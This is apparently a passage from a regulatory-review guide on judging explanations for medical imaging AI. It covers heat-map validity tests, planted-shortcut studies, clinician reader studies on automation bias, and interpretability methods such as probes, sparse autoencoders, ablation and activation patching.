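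The same team trained a second copy of each classifier from a different random start and measured how similar the two copies' maps were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs, similarity ranged from 0.176 with SmoothGrad to 0.643 with XRAI, while two copies of the purpose-built network agreed at 0.976. When the second classifier had a different architecture, no method reached 0.5. The results for collapsed lungs were as follows, with 0.5 as the pass mark for similarity:

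| Method | Beats the fixed shape | Changes when weights are random | Repeats after retraining | Repeats with another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No | No | No | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | No | No | No | No |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Guided Backprop | No | Yes | No | No |
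| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| XRAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |

XRAI's row shows that a method can be the best at finding the disease and the most repeatable, yet fail the weight test on both sets of X-rays. A method that mainly followed the visible structure of the chest would produce this pattern, because that structure stays the same when someone retrains or scrambles the network. Poor repeatability is not always a fault, because two networks may reach the same accuracy using different cues, and faithful maps of them should then differ.

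Heat maps also fell short in a larger comparison in 2022, in which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others tested seven methods on ten conditions, including fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart. All seven located disease less well than radiologists did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the researchers as concluding that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

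Both studies use experts' markings as the right answer, so their results can't distinguish a bad map from a bad model. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a chest drain, much of which lies outside the outlined area.

Testing a heat map's faithfulness requires changing the image and observing the network's output. *Attention Without Grounding* covered the highlighted patches. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest, in growing portions, and recorded the network's prediction. The best method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.735, compared with 0.683 for parts chosen at random and 0.594 for Grad-CAM.

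The researchers advise caution with this measure because its ranking contradicted their visual impression of the maps, but the experiments with scrambled networks showed that visual impressions are a poor standard. A better reason for caution is that randomly chosen parts are scattered over the whole X-ray, so they may give the network a little information about the entire image, while a compact patch covers only one area.

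### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The main hope for heat maps is that they will reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in images. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions had a striped pattern or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

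To check whether a network relied on a planted mark, the team added the mark to images the network had put in other classes and measured how often the network switched to the class paired with the mark. The team treated networks that switched more than 85 percent of the time as reliant on the mark, and those that switched less than 10 percent as clean.

The maps were useful when testers knew about the tag and looked at hand X-rays that carried it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

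A tester who did not suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, maps from networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not had a similarity of 0.75 with Guided Backprop and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the three other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. On their own scale, the lower figures indicate only weak resemblance, so the maps from those three methods did differ. But a regulator normally has no clean network for comparison, and an odd-looking map of a hand would not show that the network relies on a tag absent from the image.

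The maps also produced false positives. When the tag was present but the network ignored it, the maps still resembled the ideal tag map, with a similarity between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted drain on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that a program relies on drains. If a method highlighted the drain for nine in ten programs that used it and six in ten that did not, the highlight would do little to show whether a given program used the drain.

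Another method in the study, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's answer depends on a concept that testers define with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when testers supplied examples of them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It failed to detect the blur, and it could not detect a concept that testers had not defined.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted mark, the median answers were:

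| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants somewhat warier, but only those who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. The task involved dogs rather than X-rays, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained device reviewer would do.

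*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some after-the-fact methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score every type of method on that task. Maps did help in the COVID-19 work, but those researchers also edited images. A reviewer would need to do the same, because the false alarms mean a suspicious map is only a reason to investigate further. *Mask of Truth*, a recent study of how models respond to unexpected regions of medical images, notes that techniques for detecting such biases often look for only one type, which must be known in advance.

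### Newer models and written reasons

These problems persist in newer models. *Attention Without Grounding* found that heat maps from medical vision-language models did worse than those from ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, so a good result for an older classifier does not carry over to a newer product that also writes text.

The written reasons that such a product gives have one clear advantage over a heat map, which is that they make claims a radiologist can check on the X-ray, such as "there is a fine line parallel to the left chest wall." But Bhowal and Mahanta's editing experiments showed that a reader cannot assume such text determined the model's answer.

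Text explanations can be tested in roughly the same way as heat maps. A tester can edit the image to remove the line that the sentence mentions and see whether the sentence and the diagnosis both disappear from the model's output. If the model still describes the line, the text does not come from what is in the image.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

An explanation of doubtful accuracy might still be useful if it prompted clinicians to reject bad AI advice. They need help doing so because automation bias is strong in medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

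| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. Experience may protect readers more in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

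The most direct test of whether heat maps reduce this problem used an AI model that its designers had deliberately biased. Between April 2022 and January 2023, researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Each participant saw several written cases with chest X-rays. The AI's advice came from a standard model for some cases and a biased one for others, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a case in which the biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of old age such as bone density, and its heat map plainly highlighted areas outside the lungs.

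Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, so the maps reduced the loss by about 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2).

That interval is consistent with a benefit of several points, so the study does not prove that the maps were useless. But they clearly failed to undo most of the damage, even though they accurately showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. The participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed more quickly that a highlighted bone has no bearing on pneumonia.

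In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University ran another randomized study with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was wrong on two of them. Half of the explanations were local (boxes drawn around the important areas) and half were global (a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison). When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

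Physicians shown local explanations also accepted the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It saves time if the program is good, but makes physicians less accurate if the program is bad.

Radiologists on the research team had drawn the boxes and chosen the comparison images by hand, which made the explanations much tidier than a real heat map, but physicians still did poorly when the advice was wrong. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the study cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

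Later studies suggest that the form of an explanation matters more than its presence. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers' accuracy generally fell when they saw a heat map and rose again once they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning and also relied on the model more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

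The result with step-by-step reasoning is the best evidence so far that an after-the-fact explanation can help, but it does not show that the text described the model's actual computation. A well-argued paragraph could help a radiologist as a colleague's opinion does, by naming findings to check, even if the model reached its answer in a different way.

### The "false hope" argument and the replies to it

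In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods offer false hope for justifying individual medical decisions. Even when a heat map highlights the right area, it does not show what the model detected there. On an X-ray labeled as pneumonia, the model might have detected the cloudy area a radiologist would look for, the border of the heart, or a texture left by the machine. The clinician has to interpret the highlighted area, and people tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves. An explanation may therefore reassure clinicians when it should not. They recommend thorough validation of performance instead, and would reserve explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's overall behavior.

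In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They cite cases where explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more, and they favor validating systems both before and after they go into use. But they also warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and would require developers to invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

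One reply is that better methods exist. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch of the image separately and averages the results, so its map is part of the calculation rather than a later reconstruction. The map can show which patches raised the score, but the main objection still applies, because if a patch contains both a drain and the edge of a lung, the map doesn't show which of them mattered.

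Another reply is that maps help developers find faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death, so its predictions would go wrong if visiting patterns changed. This reply is sound, but Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam already accept such uses. A few misleading maps do little harm to a developer, who can look at hundreds of explanations, form a suspicion and test it, whereas a clinician sees one map for one patient and cannot test it.

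Supporters also point out that clinicians ask for explanations. A hospital may find it hard to introduce a program that its doctors do not trust, but doctors' preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly, although its maps had changed little when researchers scrambled the whole network in 2018. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the type of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice.

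The argument is therefore strong against heat maps shown to clinicians to explain a particular flag, but weaker against written explanations, because the 2026 results suggest that some formats improve decisions. Those results support treating an explanation as a product feature whose benefit the maker has to demonstrate in use.

### What to ask when a submission includes heat maps

A reviewer should begin by asking what the company claims the map shows, because each claim needs different evidence.

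| The company's claim | What to ask for | What a passing answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows where the disease is | A comparison with radiologists' outlines and with one fixed shape used for every patient | The map clearly beats the fixed shape and comes close to the radiologists |
| The map shows what the program used | The weight test on the submitted program, and scores before and after covering the highlighted areas | The map changes when the weights are random, and covering highlighted areas lowers the score far more than covering other areas of the same size |
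| The maps show that the program does not rely on shortcuts | A blind trial on networks with planted shortcuts and on clean ones | Testers who do not know the shortcuts find most of them and seldom accuse a clean network |
| The map helps clinicians catch errors | A randomized reader study that includes wrong advice and a group without maps | Readers with maps reject more of the wrong advice and keep as much of the right advice |

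A heat map is probably the wrong tool if a company claims only to show where the disease is. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to outline the disease directly, which worked much better in their tests. The outline would be a second prediction with its own accuracy figures, and the company should not present it as the reason for the flag.

The reviewer should also ask how the company chose the maps in its file, because a few attractive examples don't show how the program usually behaves. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for evaluating explanations, suggests comparing what contributed most to correct and incorrect predictions. For the pneumothorax program, this means randomly sampling maps from correct flags, false alarms, missed collapses and correctly unflagged X-rays. If the maps highlight the drain in most correct flags, and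 most of the missed patients have no drain, the reviewer has good reason to ask for separate accuracy figures for patients with and without drains.

To find out whether the program relies on the drain, the company could digitally erase the drain from flagged X-rays and run the program again. It should also erase something of similar size elsewhere in the chest, because editing an image can itself change the score. The program passes if both edits leave the score almost unchanged and erasing the edge of the collapsed lung lowers it sharply. This test does not require a heat map, although looking at one may have prompted it.

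A blind trial also needs to be large enough. If testers examine 30 clean networks and flag none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 10 percent, by the same calculation that applies to missed diagnoses. For a reader study, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Average accuracy could stay the same even if a heat map corrected some errors and caused as many others.

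A company that has none of this evidence can still leave the map out of the product, as Neurocareai did with CXRDetectAI.

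## Checking claims about how a model works inside

Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray can show whether a model's score depends on the drain, but someone has to suspect that first. Looking inside the model might reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Developers can make this easier by building a model whose reasoning people can read. With an ordinary neural network, an analyst has to find out what the internal parts respond to, then change those parts and see how the output changes.

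### Models that people can read

The best-known case for readable models is a 2015 pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. The aim was to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. In a 1990s project, a neural network had made the most accurate predictions. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of records, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of dying below that of other pneumonia patients. A model that followed the rule could have sent these patients home without the intensive care they needed.

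The earlier team decided against using the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana's team returned to the problem with a model that adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, *β* is a constant, and each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age or asthma. The model learns a function *f* for each fact and for some pairs of facts. Doctors can plot every function, see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and remove or redraw that function. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque models.

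Checking the model against past patients' outcomes would not have exposed this fault, because the asthma rule made its predictions for those patients more accurate. A trial that used the model to decide who went home might have exposed it, but only by harming patients. Even with the readable model, recognizing the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

This design suits records with a few dozen facts per patient. On an X-ray, each fact would be the brightness of one pixel, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a graph for one pixel. In 2021, Alina Barnett, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published a readable design for mammograms. Their network compares parts of a suspicious mass with typical examples from its training images, such as masses with spiky edges. It uses the similarity scores to classify the edge of the mass, then estimates the chance of cancer from that classification.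 A radiologist can check each comparison and reject a bad one. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarity scores in a way people can't read, so two patches could match because the same machine took both images.

### Probes show what information is present

To study a network that nobody designed to be readable, an analyst starts with its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. For chest drains, it could take this form:

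P(drain) = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The list *h* holds the activations from one layer for one X-ray, and *σ* turns any number into a probability. The analyst chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit X-rays that people have labeled by whether they show a drain, then tests the probe on other X-rays.

An accurate probe shows that the layer carries information about drains, but not that the program uses this information to detect collapsed lungs. If most of the X-rays with drains came from one hospital, the probe might also be accurate because it detects the hospital rather than the drains. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking the examples used to fit a probe for confounding factors.

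### Sparse autoencoders propose features

A probe can find only what the analyst has labels for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and could in principle find a shortcut nobody had thought of. It also addresses a problem with interpreting single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Bardia Khosravi, a radiology resident, gives an example in *Beyond Explainability: Opening the Black Box from Within*, where one neuron in a chest X-ray model might respond both to a collapsed lung and to fluid around the lung.

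The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations *x* as a longer list of features *h*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, give the basic version of what it minimizes during training:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the rebuilt version *x̂*. The second term penalizes the total activity of the features, with a weight *λ* that the analyst sets. Suppose one description of an X-ray uses three features with activities 2, 1 and 1 and leaves an error of 1, while another uses a single feature with activity 3 and leaves an error of 3. If *λ* is 0.5, the three-feature description has the lower loss, 3 compared with 4.5. If *λ* is 3, the single-feature description has the lower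 loss, 12 compared with 13. The list of features therefore depends partly on the analyst's settings. It can also change if the analyst repeats the training from a different random start.

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what those images have in common, often with a language model's help. The name is a guess based on correlation, so *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test by controlled experiment.

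### Ablation and patching test causes

In ablation, an analyst disables part of a network, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measures the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues define three scores for such experiments:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the part working / normal performance

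specificity = effect on the target behavior / total effect on all behaviors tested

The drain-reading program normally catches 98 percent of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 60 percent in the others. Suppose that disabling its drain feature lowers these rates to 40 and 59 percent. The feature's necessity for detection in patients with drains is 1 − 40/98, or 0.59. Its specificity is 58/59, or 0.98, because 58 of the 59 percentage points lost are among those patients. If disabling the same number of other, equally strong features barely changes either rate, the company has good evidence that the program relies on drains.

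Activation patching inserts activity instead of removing it. The analyst runs the program on an X-ray with a drain, saves the activity of one part, and inserts it while the program processes a copy of the X-ray with the drain erased. The effect is the copy's score with the insertion minus its score without it. If the score rises sharply, that part can carry the drain's influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on a sound classifier by inserting activity from a recording of a vacuum cleaner to see whether the answer changes to "vacuum cleaner". Each part needs its own run, so searching a large network takes a lot of computing.

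Khosravi describes a medical example from the AI company Anthropic. A language model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for preeclampsia, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The experiment provides causal evidence about one case but does not show how often the model reasons this way.

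Ablation experiments can understate a part's importance because later layers sometimes compensate for the damage, which *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes as the Hydra effect. They can also overstate it, so *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size in the same place would produce. It also notes that results depend on what replaces the disabled activity and how the analyst measures the output.

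Patching can also mislead because the inserted activity may change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows how a search can combine one internal direction that tells the inputs apart with another that pushes the output toward the desired answer. The combination behaves like a real feature when manipulated, even though the network does not use it that way. A high success rate in patching experiments therefore does not by itself show that the network uses the proposed feature.

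| Method | What a positive result shows | Cause or correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A layer carries certain information | Correlation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Certain patterns of activity recur | Correlation, until someone changes the features |
| Ablation | The output depends on the disabled part | Cause, if matched controls have much less effect |
| Activation patching | A part can carry an influence to the output | Cause, if the network normally uses that route |

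### What researchers have found inside medical models

Several teams have used sparse autoencoders on medical image models since 2024. Some only named the features they found, while others also tested what the features do.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and found that the autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the model's original ones, judging by correlations, a measure of how focused each feature was, and names supplied by another AI model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that ten features could preserve up to 87.8 percent of performance on later tasks. Like a good probe, the second result shows that a few features contain most of the useful information, but neither result shows that a diagnostic program relies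 on those features.

Abdulaal and colleagues went further and used features to write chest X-ray reports. A language model described each feature after reading the reports of the X-rays that activated it most. For a new X-ray, the system turned the descriptions of the active features into a report. The researchers tested two features, for an enlarged heart and for a pacemaker, by changing them and having an image generator draw the result. The generated X-rays changed as expected, which supports those two labels. The other labels are less certain, because reports that mention a collapsed lung often mention a drain too, and a language model could easily mislabel a drain feature as a collapsed lung.

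In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of nearly all the features they found in MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict when the feature would be active. Random guessing would score 0.5. Only 288 of 16,384 features scored above 0.75, and 7,500 scored below 0.5. One of the highest-scoring features, at 0.96, responded to mentions of placing or removing a chest tube. MAIRA-2 therefore represents chest tubes distinctly, but the score doesn't measure whether they affect its findings.

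The team then increased the activity of selected features while MAIRA-2 wrote reports. Increasing a useful feature should change what the report says about that feature's subject and little else. The best feature did this in 11.3 percent of reports, and overall the changes to other subjects outnumbered the intended ones. In one example, increasing a feature described as notifying someone by telephone added a small collapsed lung to a report that had originally ruled one out. These causal tests showed that plausible labels were poor guides to what most of the features did.

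In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) used ablation on a mammography model that detects masses and suspicious calcium deposits. Keeping only about ten of 16,384 features preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy in several tests, and removing more than ten of the most active features lowered accuracy sharply. Nakka did not compare this with removing equally active features chosen at random, so part of the drop may reflect the amount of activity removed. Nakka also found a feature that responded to the image background, and concluded that the model partly relies on irrelevant areas. But this feature was active whether or not the image showed calcium deposits, so it could not separate the two groups by itself. Disabling it alone would test the conclusion more directly.

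The most thorough test involves prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3 (the mildest) to pattern 5. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features and used outlines drawn by pathologists to name 69 of them after particular gland shapes. A second network graded the tissue using all 2,048 features. The researchers then removed the named features for each pattern and counted how many areas the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features on 100 of the slides.

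| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for the random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network depends on the named features. The random sets matched them in number and in how often they were active, but not in how strongly. The named features are 3.4 percent of all features but typically account for 42 percent of the activity in tumor tissue, so removing them may have disturbed the network more than removing a random set. A control matched for strength would show how much this matters, although the mismatch is unlikely to explain differences this large.

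Zafeiriou and colleagues also repeated the naming step seven times, three of them with newly trained autoencoders. Five of the six gland-shape maps built from the features kept almost the same accuracy. On biopsies from another hospital, the map for one important gland shape had an AUROC of 0.849 without retraining. However, the grading network uses the autoencoder's features directly, so a company would have to rebuild an existing product to add this kind of explanation.

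| Study | Model | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | Chest X-rays and reports | No, labels and correlations only |
| Wesp and colleagues | Medical images | No, labels and retained performance only |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Two features, using generated images |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Chest X-ray reports | Yes, with mostly unintended effects |
| Nakka | Mammograms | Yes, without a random control |
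| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Prostate biopsies | Yes, with 20 random controls per pattern |

Most of this work concerns how models recognize ordinary findings. *CRAFT* (2026), which traces failures in medical vision-language models, notes that earlier mechanistic studies of such models did not examine how the models fail in clinical use. A regulator would care most about those failures.

### Trying to correct errors from the inside

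In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues tested whether knowing a model's internals could help fix its mistakes. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Physicians had judged that 144 did. Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can read and adjust, detected 51 of the hazards (35 percent). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 (45 percent).

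A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. Basu and colleagues concluded that Qwen knew about most of the hazards it failed to report, and put the gap between its knowledge and its answers at 53 percentage points. They then tried four ways of closing gaps like this one:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard to fixed values.
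- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and held 20 hazard-related features at the average level seen in detected hazards.
- Also in Qwen, they used a "logit lens", which converts activity at each layer into predicted words, to find the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most. There they added a correction that they called activation patching.
- Finally, they added a similar correction, called a truthfulness separator vector, at the layer where the probe worked best.

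A good method would correct many missed hazards and spoil few correct detections:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Same procedure with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) | Not reported |
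| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | Not reported |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) | Not completed |

The figures for concepts cover only the cases a physician wrote. The strongest separator vector did best but still left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 5, the vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6, so the vector's effect was probably more than chance.

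The Steerling-8B result is a strong reason for caution about readable models. Adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones. The best setting also switched off the hazard concepts, which should have made the model miss more hazards if the concepts worked as their names suggest. Nearly all the concepts were almost inactive, so the model's answers apparently depended mainly on other parts of the network.

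### How large the gap really is

The 53-point figure is an AUROC minus a sensitivity, and only the sensitivity depends on the model's decision threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96 percent of the cases correctly, while Qwen answered 281 of 400 correctly, or 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

Even this gap comes partly from how the study scored the answers. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted the hazard as missed if it found none. With a broader list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45 percent (about 65 hazards) to 73 percent (about 105). Qwen's answers had therefore flagged roughly half of the 79 "missed" hazards in other words, such as advice to contact the patient's provider. Basu and colleagues argue that this problem affects the answers equally before and after an intervention. But an intervention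 could still be counted as correcting an answer when it only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

A probe could also do fairly well by recognizing who wrote the text, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Ranking every physician-written case as more hazardous than every real message would achieve an AUROC of 83 percent without any medical information. The study does not report the probe's results separately for the two sources.

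The published figures limit how much the source of the cases could matter. The 144 hazardous and 256 harmless cases form 36,864 pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case, and an AUROC of 98.2 percent means the probe misordered only about 660 of them. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 pairs. Even if all the errors fell among those pairs, the probe would have ordered about 93 percent of them correctly, so it must have detected more than the source. Much less is certain about real messages, because only 12 of them were hazardous. If all the errors fell among pairs of real messages, the probe would have ordered just 71 percent of those pairs correctly.

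It is also doubtful that the probe measured what Qwen "knew". Its AUROC was already 96 percent at the first layer, before most of the network's processing. Words such as "overdose" may be enough on their own to identify many hazards. Training the same kind of probe on simple word counts would test this, but the study reports no such test.

The failure of the autoencoder features is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 62,662 sets of activations from the 400 cases, whereas Bouzid and colleagues used 34.7 million in their study of MAIRA-2. About 1,455 of the 16,384 features in Basu and colleagues' autoencoder were active for each word or word fragment, compared with 256 of 16,384 in the MAIRA-2 study, so it hardly separated the activity into distinct features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers canceled the effect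 of the intervention, but the intervention may also have been too weak to affect anything, since the random version had no effect either.

The last two methods were also nearly the same, so the study compared fewer approaches than it appears to. Both computed the average difference in activity between detected and missed hazards and added it to a late layer. Neither was patching in the usual sense, which inserts activity from another input. The study also tested these corrections on the same cases it had used to compute them. This would normally make a method look better than it is, but both still did poorly. The study supports the conclusion that a good probe result does not by itself provide a way to correct a model's answers, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests.

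### Reproducibility and coverage

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare them directly. A regulator who had received only one of the first two studies would have had little reason to doubt it.

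Small choices can produce such conflicts. The ranking of a network's important parts can depend on whether an analyst measures raw scores or probabilities, and altered inputs can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. The paper therefore recommends testing several kinds of altered input, running each method on scrambled networks, and reporting cases where an explanation fails. It also proposes a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which could lead to shared guidelines. It warns against treating those guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct.

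Barez and colleagues would judge a mechanistic claim on five qualities: whether the importance assigned to each part matches the effect of changing it, how much of the model's behavior the claim covers, whether the finding survives new random starts and small changes in method, whether the causal tests hold, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They acknowledge that thresholds for these measures may lack a theoretical basis and that testing all five takes substantial resources. A regulator could therefore adopt the measures now but would have to set its own thresholds.

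It is easy to overstate how much of a model's behavior an explanation covers. An autoencoder can reproduce 95 percent of the variation in a network's activity and still omit something rare that decides a few diagnoses. Barez and colleagues separately measure how well the activity is reconstructed and how much of the behavior an explanation accounts for. In the prostate study, about half of the areas assigned to pattern 4 kept that label after the named features were removed. An account based on those features would therefore leave much of the network's use of pattern 4 unexplained.

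### A checklist for mechanistic claims

Suppose the maker of the pneumothorax program reports that a particular internal feature makes the program respond to drains. A reviewer could ask for five things, and the prostate study shows how far current research can provide them.

| Requirement | What the company should supply | What the prostate study offers |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction stated in advance | A record, made before the experiment, of which scores should fall, by how much and for which patients | The names imply which pattern should become rarer, but not by how much |
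| An intervention | Results with the feature disabled, and with its activity inserted into X-rays without drains | Removal of the named features |
| A random control | The same experiment on many other sets of features, matched in number, frequency and strength | 20 random sets, matched in number and frequency |
| Replication at new sites | The same experiment on patients from other hospitals, and on a retrained copy of the program | Maps tested on outside biopsies and after retraining; the removal figures above come from the same source as the training slides |
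| Share of behavior explained | How much of the effect disappears with the feature, and which cases remain unexplained | About 98% for pattern 3, half for pattern 4 and 90% for pattern 5 |

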